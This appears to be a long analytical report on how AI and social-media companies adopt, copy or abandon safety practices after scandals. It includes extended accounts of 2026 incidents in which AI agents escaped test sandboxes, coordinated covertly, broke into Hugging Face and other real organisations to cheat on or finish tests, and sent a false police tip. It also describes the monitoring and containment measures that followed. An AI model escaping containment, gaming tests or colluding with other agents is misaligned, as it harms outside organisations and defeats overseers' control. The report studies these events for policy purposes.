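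Age estimation covers teenagers whose parents have done nothing. ChatGPT applies the safer settings when a user's age is uncertain, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*. This can restrict adults too. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the software identifies 90 percent of them but mistakes 5 percent of adults for teenagers. It would miss 10 teenagers and restrict 45 adults, who would make up a third of everyone it restricted. To miss fewer teenagers, a company would have to restrict more adults.

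Common Sense Media has tested several of the products, though it also advised OpenAI on its parental controls. It rated both the under-13 and the teenage versions of Gemini "High Risk". Its *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* reports that both seemed to be the adult product with extra filters, and that both failed to recognise serious symptoms of mental illness. Claude did better in a crisis, offering crisis resources and holding firm when testers posing as teenagers pushed back or changed the subject (Common Sense Media, 2026). Common Sense Media still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support.

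These tests rate each product at a single point in time, so they can't measure how much a new safeguard improved it. In September 2025, Ryan McBain, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, called the changes at OpenAI and Meta "incremental steps". He said that without independent benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards, the public was still relying on companies to regulate themselves.

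A year later, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, child-safety experts were still asking the company to prove it deserved trust, according to *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026). Mills reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached minors towards self-harm, and that Texas filed its own suit nine days later. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true, or whether the newer protections were in place at the time.

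### Grok and sexual images

Around New Year 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok complied, producing thousands of nude images, including some of minors (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

xAI retreated in two steps. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which the British government criticised as turning the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January the company said that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. This was plainly an own-scandal effect, but governments had applied so much pressure by then that public anger alone can't take the credit.

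The fix was incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, even though they had told it the people pictured did not consent. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests.

The Grok scandal gave competitors little to change in their written policies. OpenAI and Google already prohibited sexual images of real people made without consent, so the scandal can't have caused those rules. Anthropic did not sell a comparable product, and its *Child safety guidance for developers* states that Claude does not produce photorealistic images or video.

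OpenAI and Google had stronger rules than enforcement. *Wired* had reported in December 2025 that people were using ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. The two companies may have strengthened their filters after the xAI scandal, but outsiders could not easily have noticed. Both could publicly attribute the scandal to xAI's judgement, since xAI, unlike them, had advertised a "spicy" mode for its image generator.

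### The EU ban on nudification

The Grok scandal affected xAI's competitors through the law. The amendments to the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 did not ban "nudification", the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. The European Parliament and the member states added a ban after the outcry over Grok. Nudification apps had existed for years, so legislators might have acted eventually, but the timing makes the outcry a likely reason that they acted when they did.

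The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers child sexual abuse material, as well as realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

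The ban also covers general-purpose products. Providers may not sell an AI system in the EU without adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, against making such material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Even a company that felt no embarrassment over Grok must now keep its filters working.

Enforcement of the ban has started unevenly. The week before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to limit the spread of these tools, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

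The specialised sites are the hardest to influence. Their business is undressing people in photographs, so they have no good reputation to protect, and a scandal at another company may even bring them customers. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU one day after the ban began.

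## How AI companies reacted to OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in in 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar behaviour. By contrast, most AI companies had changed their protections for teenagers only after a scandal of their own. The Hugging Face case is the closest thing to a direct test of the rival-scandal effect among frontier AI companies, because we know when the scandal broke, when three competitors responded publicly, and the reason at least one of them gave.

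### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to look for ways to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to message each other, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

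Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test on 20 July and published an account the next day, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by 24 July OpenAI faced growing calls to explain how the break-in had happened. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from it. OpenAI added some detail in updates on 28 and 29 July, and announced that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, would investigate how the models had behaved.

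### Anthropic searches its own tests

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet on Thursday 23 July. They saw signs of trouble that day and halted all of the company's hacking tests. By the next day they had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It also encouraged other AI companies to search their own records.

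All three break-ins happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that checks AI models' hacking abilities for their developers. In these tests, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. This was a different fault from the one OpenAI had reported. Claude used basic techniques to break into real systems, mostly assuming they were part of the exercise. In one case, the fictional company shared its name with a real website.

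Two kinds of incident occurred that summer. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier at Hugging Face, whereas the tests built by Irregular had none.

Anthropic's search is the best example so far of a rival-scandal effect at an AI company, judged by the tests of cause. It began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, too soon for most other explanations. Anthropic was highly exposed, since it ran the same kind of test on models of similar ability. It also said publicly, as few companies do, that it had begun the search "in response to this incident". Only the no-threat test is uninformative, as it usually is for large AI developers.

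Anthropic could probably have kept the three break-ins quiet for some time, since the two organisations it had made contact with by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. If OpenAI had not been disgraced, the break-ins might well have gone unnoticed in old test records.

Anthropic used the comparison to its advantage. It praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own case differed. It had found the incidents through its own review, its models had used an open path, and its most recent model had stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the models' own aims and judgement.

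Six weeks later, on 9 September, Anthropic partly withdrew that judgement. After a longer study, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation, and that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. A company that discloses quickly will sometimes get its first account wrong, and the error is likely to favour the company.

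### Nine, fifteen and fifty-nine days

Two more competitors confirmed that break-ins had happened during Irregular's tests. The table shows each company's adoption lag, which here is the time from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July to the company's own public disclosure.

| Company | Break-ins first confirmed | Date | Adoption lag | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three | 30 July | 9 days | Its own search |
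| Meta | One | 5 August | 15 days | A report by The Information |
| Google | Three | 18 September | 59 days | A report by *The Wall Street Journal* |

In a brief statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, much as in the "previously reported instances with other companies". That phrase suggests that earlier disclosures made the incident easier to confirm, since Meta could present it as one of a series. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a spokesperson promised a "full retrospective" once Meta had all the facts.

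Google's three incidents happened in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model guessed passwords in one case, found login details in a public repository in the other two, and stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. According to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026), Google learned of the incidents at the end of July but thought they did not require public disclosure. It therefore said nothing for about seven weeks, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were in the news for similar events.

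Google's security team privately contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. Those steps arguably mattered most for safety, but Google took them without telling the public, and it did not see that it owed the public an account until reporters pressed it.

The lags of 15 and 59 days therefore reflect how quickly reporters found out as much as how willing the companies were to talk. Meta may have been about to publish anyway, but Google seems not to have been, and might never have published without the newspaper.

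Differences in exposure to blame don't explain the order in which the companies disclosed either. Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used the same tester and had the same fault, so they were open to much the same blame, yet Google took more than six times as long as Anthropic to disclose. If anything, Google's risk grew as it waited, because each competitor's disclosure made Google's silence look worse.

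### How the warning reached Meta and Google

Meta and Google did not have to search their own records to learn that something had gone wrong, because Irregular told them. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports Irregular's confirmation that the incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta, along with some at OpenAI, were all part of one issue, and that it had told the developers in late July. (The OpenAI incidents in this group are separate from the attack on Hugging Face.)

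The dates suggest that the scandal started the process. Without them, a serious rival explanation would be that customers were reacting to a supplier's notice about a fault, not to the scandal.

1. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.
2. On 23 July Anthropic began its search because of that disclosure.
3. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. According to Anthropic, neither company had known about the open connection before.
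4. By the end of July Irregular had told the other developers.

If this account is complete, Meta and Google learned of the fault because of OpenAI's scandal, through an ordinary message from a supplier. They didn't need to fear for their reputations to see that they should fix it. A scandal can evidently spread a precaution through business relationships, perhaps faster than through embarrassment, but a supplier warns only its own customers.

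The lags change when measured from Irregular's message. If Meta and Google heard between 27 and 31 July, Meta took 5 to 9 days to go public and Google took 49 to 53, which still looks slow.

Constantin argues that because the incidents at the four companies share a cause, a badly configured test, they point to a problem with a supplier rather than with what the companies' models can do. This is fair for the tests built by Irregular, but it shouldn't be applied to Hugging Face, where the models defeated OpenAI's own environment.

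It is also unclear how much Irregular is to blame. A source told Sabin's outlet, Axios, that the AI companies and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic admitted it could have checked the connection and read the records more carefully. Irregular told Reuters in August that no issues remained open and that it was writing a white paper on how to run such tests safely.

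### What spread and what did not

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic searched old test records, disclosed what they found, halted testing until it was safer, and let outsiders investigate. Meta and Google also made disclosures, and Meta said it was investigating, but neither company publicly mentioned halting tests or using an outside investigator.

The companies' disclosures differed in detail as much as in speed. Anthropic described each break-in step by step, including the points where its models continued despite signs that their targets were real, and later released the full record of the worst case. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Meta and Google gave the press a few sentences each.

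Outside investigations also differed between companies. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, unpaid. They received more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' actions but looked mostly at one week in July. Wijk and colleagues write that the inquiry did not cover earlier misbehaviour during training, a later intrusion by the agents into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the findings, but the investigators wrote that, apart from removals they noted, it had taken out nothing important to their conclusions.

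Anthropic offered METR better terms than OpenAI did. Its agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended, covered records from outside the period of the incidents, and let employees share confidential information. Anthropic may have wanted to outdo OpenAI, or it may have had longer to negotiate. METR does not seem to have published its findings on these incidents by early December.

A smaller METR review that autumn had much weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report under review. Anthropic could veto publication, but it didn't do so or redact anything. METR expected wider access in future because Anthropic had since announced new terms for independent evaluators. Still, when a company announces an "outside review", the reviewers may have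 done anything from interviewing staff to reading the company's own report.

The Decoder reports that soon after OpenAI's disclosure, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. As with frontier safety frameworks, two companies may have acted similarly partly because the same organisation advised them to.

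### Companies missing from the record

Anthropic asked the whole industry to search old records, but the known responses come from a small part of it. Irregular's statement covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Coverage of the Irregular incidents includes no comparable public account from xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or any leading Chinese developer.

Some of these companies may have said nothing because they had not used Irregular, or because they had searched and found nothing worth reporting. Others may not have looked, or may have looked and kept quiet, as Google did. Their silence does not prove that they ignored the warning. But a norm of disclosure would let outsiders tell these cases apart, because a company that had searched and found nothing would say so.

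A lab's silence about its own incidents is also easy to overlook. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* referred to incidents "reported by every major AI lab", weeks before Google had confirmed any of its own. In September, Sabin called Google "one of the only AI labs" that had not disclosed a breach of this kind, which implies that at least one other lab had not done so either.

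Three competitors made public disclosures after the break-in, but only one did so on its own initiative. Because perhaps a dozen companies could have done the same, this one clear case of voluntary disclosure is limited evidence that safety norms spread through rivals' scandals.

### The reviews widen in the autumn

In August, while collecting records to give to METR, Anthropic staff found another set of test runs with internet access, which the company's first search had missed. One run contained a fourth break-in, from January. Preparing for an outside investigation had led Anthropic to find the omission before the investigators started work.

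Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic had reported break-ins in July, and by October it was disclosing much less serious incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on data or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. In one case, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website,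 which marked it as spam, and nobody acted on it. Anthropic also promised to publish such reports more often, with clear criteria for what they would include.

OpenAI's review was slower and more painful. On 28 July the company had mentioned a small number of further cases in which its models used login details they found online. By late September the known incidents included agents' leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users and the breach of an Australian government website, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Sam Altman conceded that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

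Outsiders discovered some of the incidents. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found a failed attempt to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office, apparently by OpenAI's agents. It also reported crude attempts on a Canadian government archive, though it didn't confidently attribute those to OpenAI. After the first scandal, researchers knew what to look for, so companies could no longer assume that an incident would stay private.

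Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure includes failed attempts and behaviour that testers had set out to provoke, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs of a test it could not solve otherwise. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempts.

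A company that runs more tests and reads more of the results will report more incidents. If customers and legislators compare only the totals, they will punish the companies that search hardest for incidents, and a competitor that never looks for them will seem the safest.

### Changes to how companies test

OpenAI also changed how it tests models after the break-ins. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and described stronger isolation for risky work, tighter limits on internet access and continuous checks of the company's own defences. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. If the monitoring raises a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless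 they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI needed better escalation as well as better monitoring. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who later dealt with the problem did not understand what it meant. The lesson of this near miss did not spread even between teams at the same company.

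Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking.

- **Isolation.** Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester checks this before each evaluation.
- **A trial escape.** The tester first has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision.
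- **Solvable tasks.** The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't complete a task tends to look for a way around it.
- **Clear limits.** The prompt tells the model not to use the internet, instead of asserting that it has no access.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor follows the run, and if the model exceeds its limits, the tester ends the exercise.

Most of these requirements respond to Anthropic's own incidents, so they are own-scandal effects. One related change, strengthening the sandbox itself, was a response to OpenAI's scandal. Claude had not broken out of a sandbox in any of the four break-ins, so they gave Anthropic no reason to make this change, but Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had made the need for it clear. It moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and had its own models look for ways out.

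Anthropic also built simulations that drew on OpenAI's published account to test whether its own models would behave the same way, and it thanked OpenAI for sharing the details. This supports the idea that rivals learn most when the company behind a scandal explains what happened, so Toner's demand for more information had a practical use.

The origin of Anthropic's rule about solvable tasks is harder to trace. OpenAI reported on 26 August that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic published its rule five days later. It may have taken the idea from OpenAI's report, but it may also have been responding to Claude's behavior, since Claude had looked for other targets when it couldn't reach the intended one.

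Some of the autumn's safety measures predated the scandal. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in early April, moving about 150 engineers off product work, and had frozen changes to its main training environments for about a month that spring. Both measures came too early to be reactions to the Hugging Face break-in, although Anthropic described them in the same post. OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards partly to the abilities of its next model, Astra.

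### Officials, customers and investors

Political pressure followed quickly, but too late to have prompted Anthropic's search. By 5 August a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in. That week the White House invited the leading companies to discuss its voluntary scheme for testing models. On 7 August, two days after Meta's confirmation, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose. The senator asked for answers by 7 September on whether Meta had told any federal agency, whether earlier incidents had gone unreported, and what the company would change.

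A company can anticipate such letters, and Anthropic had particular reason to, since the government had forced it to take its two most powerful models offline only weeks before. Its managers may have expected officials to ask whether Anthropic had had a similar incident, and preferred to find out first. Neither the speed of the search nor Anthropic's stated reason for it rules this out.

The threat of regulation explains less of the difference between companies. Google faced the same Congress and White House as Anthropic and could see the questions Meta had received, but it still waited. The prospect of hostile questions gives a company a reason to disclose before officials find out, but also a reason to stay quiet and hope they never do.

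After Senate talks in September on blocking unsafe models, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit came too late to have caused the summer's reforms, but it may affect how much the next company publishes about its own failures. OpenAI had released a long technical account of what went wrong, and cautious lawyers at other companies might now advise against doing the same.

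Planned share sales may also explain why some companies disclosed more than others. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. If a break-in came to light after a share sale, investors could claim that the company had misled them, so both had a motive to disclose early. Google's parent company and Meta, which were already listed, disclosed much less. But with only two companies in each group, the difference could also have other causes, such as how much each company relied on a reputation for safety.

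Customers were uneasy about all the developers. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and that security was becoming more important to companies choosing a supplier. That pressure should be strongest on developers that sell to businesses, including all four that disclosed incidents.

### The staff letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AI company employees published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

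The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development, in case it became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

Nolan connects the letter to alarm over the Hugging Face break-in, which probably helped attract signatures. But the signers were mainly worried about AI systems that design their own successors, a different problem from the one in July. Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to slow such a process, so the scandal seems to have given an existing idea a larger audience.

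The letter shows that staff at rival companies could agree on a concern. It did not commit their employers to a practice, because a company that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage, as would one that adopted an industry code when its competitors did not. So the signers turned to the government, which could hold all the companies to the same rules.

### OpenAI pauses and Anthropic does not

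The two leading companies soon differed on whether their own models required a pause, a question the letter had left open. In August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on its models because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its frontier safety framework. It put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and alignment. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

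The pause was partly a reaction to OpenAI's own scandal, which was the worse one, and to its concerns about a new model. It may also have helped to keep staff. Several senior people who worked on safety and ethics had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause.

The disagreement was also narrower than it sounded. On 31 August Anthropic revealed that it had itself paused some of its riskier training for several weeks while it built better monitoring. Both companies had stopped only part of their work, and they differed over how much needed to stop and whether to call it a pause.

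In the same post, Anthropic tried to separate two meanings of "pacing". Within a company, it means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Across the industry, it means a process that keeps companies from racing each other to the bottom, which Anthropic thought needed coordination between companies and government. Axios observed that the main developers had all taken up the word by August. For pacing to become a safety norm, they would still have to agree on what a developer should stop, for how long, and when failing to stop counts as a fault.

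They were no closer to that in late September, when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, promising to resume only once it had better safeguards. The same week, Anthropic published the system card for a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

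## Whether the adopted practices are kept

A company that announces a safety practice may never carry it out, may follow it for a year and then stop, or may rewrite the promise once keeping it becomes expensive. Sceptics think these are the usual outcomes, and that scandals mostly spread announcements from one company to another.

### Announcing a practice without following it

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organisation might announce one thing and do another. Organisations need the approval of funders, officials and the public, so they adopt the rules and job titles that outsiders expect. Those rules often get in the way of the work, so managers let the work carry on separately from them. Meyer and Rowan called this "decoupling". In one of their examples, a school system keeps careful records of who is qualified to teach but rarely checks what teachers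 do in the classroom.

The result is symbolic adoption, which needn't involve a lie. The staff who write an AI company's safety policy may be sincere but have no power over the managers who decide when to release a model.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several possible cases. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

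- **xAI** said in August 2025 that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its hacking ability "High". Critics read the company's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.
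- **Google** released an upgraded reasoning mode that month without publishing a new risk evaluation, although its score on one hard test was more than double that of the model Google said it ran on. Google pointed to tests of the earlier model, then said it had run additional ones.

The case against xAI is the clearest because its limit was a number. The other two disputes are about how to interpret wording, and no independent body can settle them before a model is released. Companies therefore have a reason to make vague promises, since it is easier to tell when a precise one has been broken.

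### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined a year later. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, and two researchers scored every company on every item, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

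The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the others.

| What the companies had promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 of 16 |
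| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, with eleven scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but 17 fits its scores for individual companies.) Theft matters because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards.

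These scores measure only the public evidence of what companies did. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the signers mostly don't develop models. A company that scored 40 percent may therefore have kept more of its commitments than its score indicates.

The scores could also exaggerate what the promises achieved. Every company reported what its models could do, but Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards this anyway because it works as advertising. The study could not show what the companies would have done if they had never signed.

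### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was more demanding, because the company could have lost its place among the leading developers by keeping it. Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table draws mainly on GovAI's comparison of the old and new policies.

| Subject | Before | After |
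|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards not ready in time** | Pause training and release | No general duty to pause |
| **Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons** | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| **Security against theft by government hackers** | Required for more dangerous models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| **AI that speeds up AI research** | Written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Higher threshold: a model that could fit two years of progress into one |
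| **Public reporting** | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

The company gave competition as its main reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

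Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It said that the ambiguity of its thresholds had made it hard to persuade others to act, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone, citing RAND, a research organisation that had judged its own highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

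Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added an internal reason. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause, so a promise meant to make the company careful also created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic did not make unreasonable judgements.

Critics mostly accept that the competition is real but disagree about who is to blame for it. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). GovAI suggests more mildly that if the trouble is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for binding rules.

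A company that keeps its limits can lose business to a rival, as a dispute that same winter showed. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But the refusal also won Anthropic customers, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts.

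### Clauses tied to competitors' conduct

Several frameworks had allowed for retreat from the start. METR's 2023 template suggested that a company could keep building more powerful models when this was no longer safe, if competitors' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the company had tried everything else. It would have to admit openly what it was doing.

Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. This clause was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise to pause was unconditional.

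OpenAI added a similar clause six months later. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first do the following:

1. Confirm that the risks have actually changed.
2. Acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
3. Judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
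4. Keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

These conditions are stricter than critics of the clause sometimes suggest, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the company has met them.

A hypothetical example shows the reasoning behind such clauses and their danger. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful biological attack is 1 percent when every company has strong safeguards, and rises to 5 percent when one company removes them. If a second company then does the same, attackers gain little and the chance rises only to 5.5 percent, so the second company can truthfully say that it added just half a percentage point.

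But neither company now has much reason to restore its safeguards. If the first does so alone, the chance falls only from 5.5 to 5 percent, because attackers can use the other model. Both would have to restore them to bring it back to 1 percent. A clause that looks harmless for each company can therefore make one company's lapse permanent for all of them.

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. It promises to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and can't yet show that the risks are contained, or when all its competitors at that level can show this and it can't.

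The promise to match competitors makes imitation a formal duty, which could help good practices spread without a scandal. The promises to delay are weaker than they look, because Anthropic would need strong evidence about all its competitors' models and concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

### How far the retreat spread among AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger limits. Some cited their competitors' conduct as a reason.

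Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers wrote that the weakened pledges had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The grades partly reflect those views. The finding about pledges depends less on opinion, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy, and Anthropic describes its own change in much the same way.

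It is harder to show that the companies copied each other. OpenAI's clause came ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise, so Anthropic's decision can't have caused it. All four companies faced the same competition and the same lack of federal law, which could have led them to make similar retreats independently. GovAI's fear that others would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse was reasonable, but the index doesn't date each change precisely enough to test it.

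### Social media platforms retreat

Social media companies have a longer record of dropping safety practices they had adopted. Elon Musk bought Twitter, later renamed X, in October 2022. Within a month he had dismissed about half of its staff, let Donald Trump back on the platform and stopped enforcing the rule against false claims about COVID-19. Other platforms later made some of the same changes.

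| Change | Twitter (X) | Meta | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets Trump return | 19 November 2022 | Announced 25 January 2023 (67 days later) | 17 March 2023 (118 days later) |
| Ends its special rules on false COVID-19 claims | 23 November 2022 | June 2023, in the United States | December 2024 |
| Shows notes by users on misleading posts | To all American users from October 2022 | Announced January 2025 | Trial from June 2024 |

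The timing test rules out part of the reverse cascade that the dates suggest. In 2021 Facebook set Trump's suspension to last two years, so it was due for review in January 2023 regardless of who owned Twitter. In July 2022, three months before Musk bought Twitter, Meta asked its Oversight Board whether to relax its COVID-19 rules.

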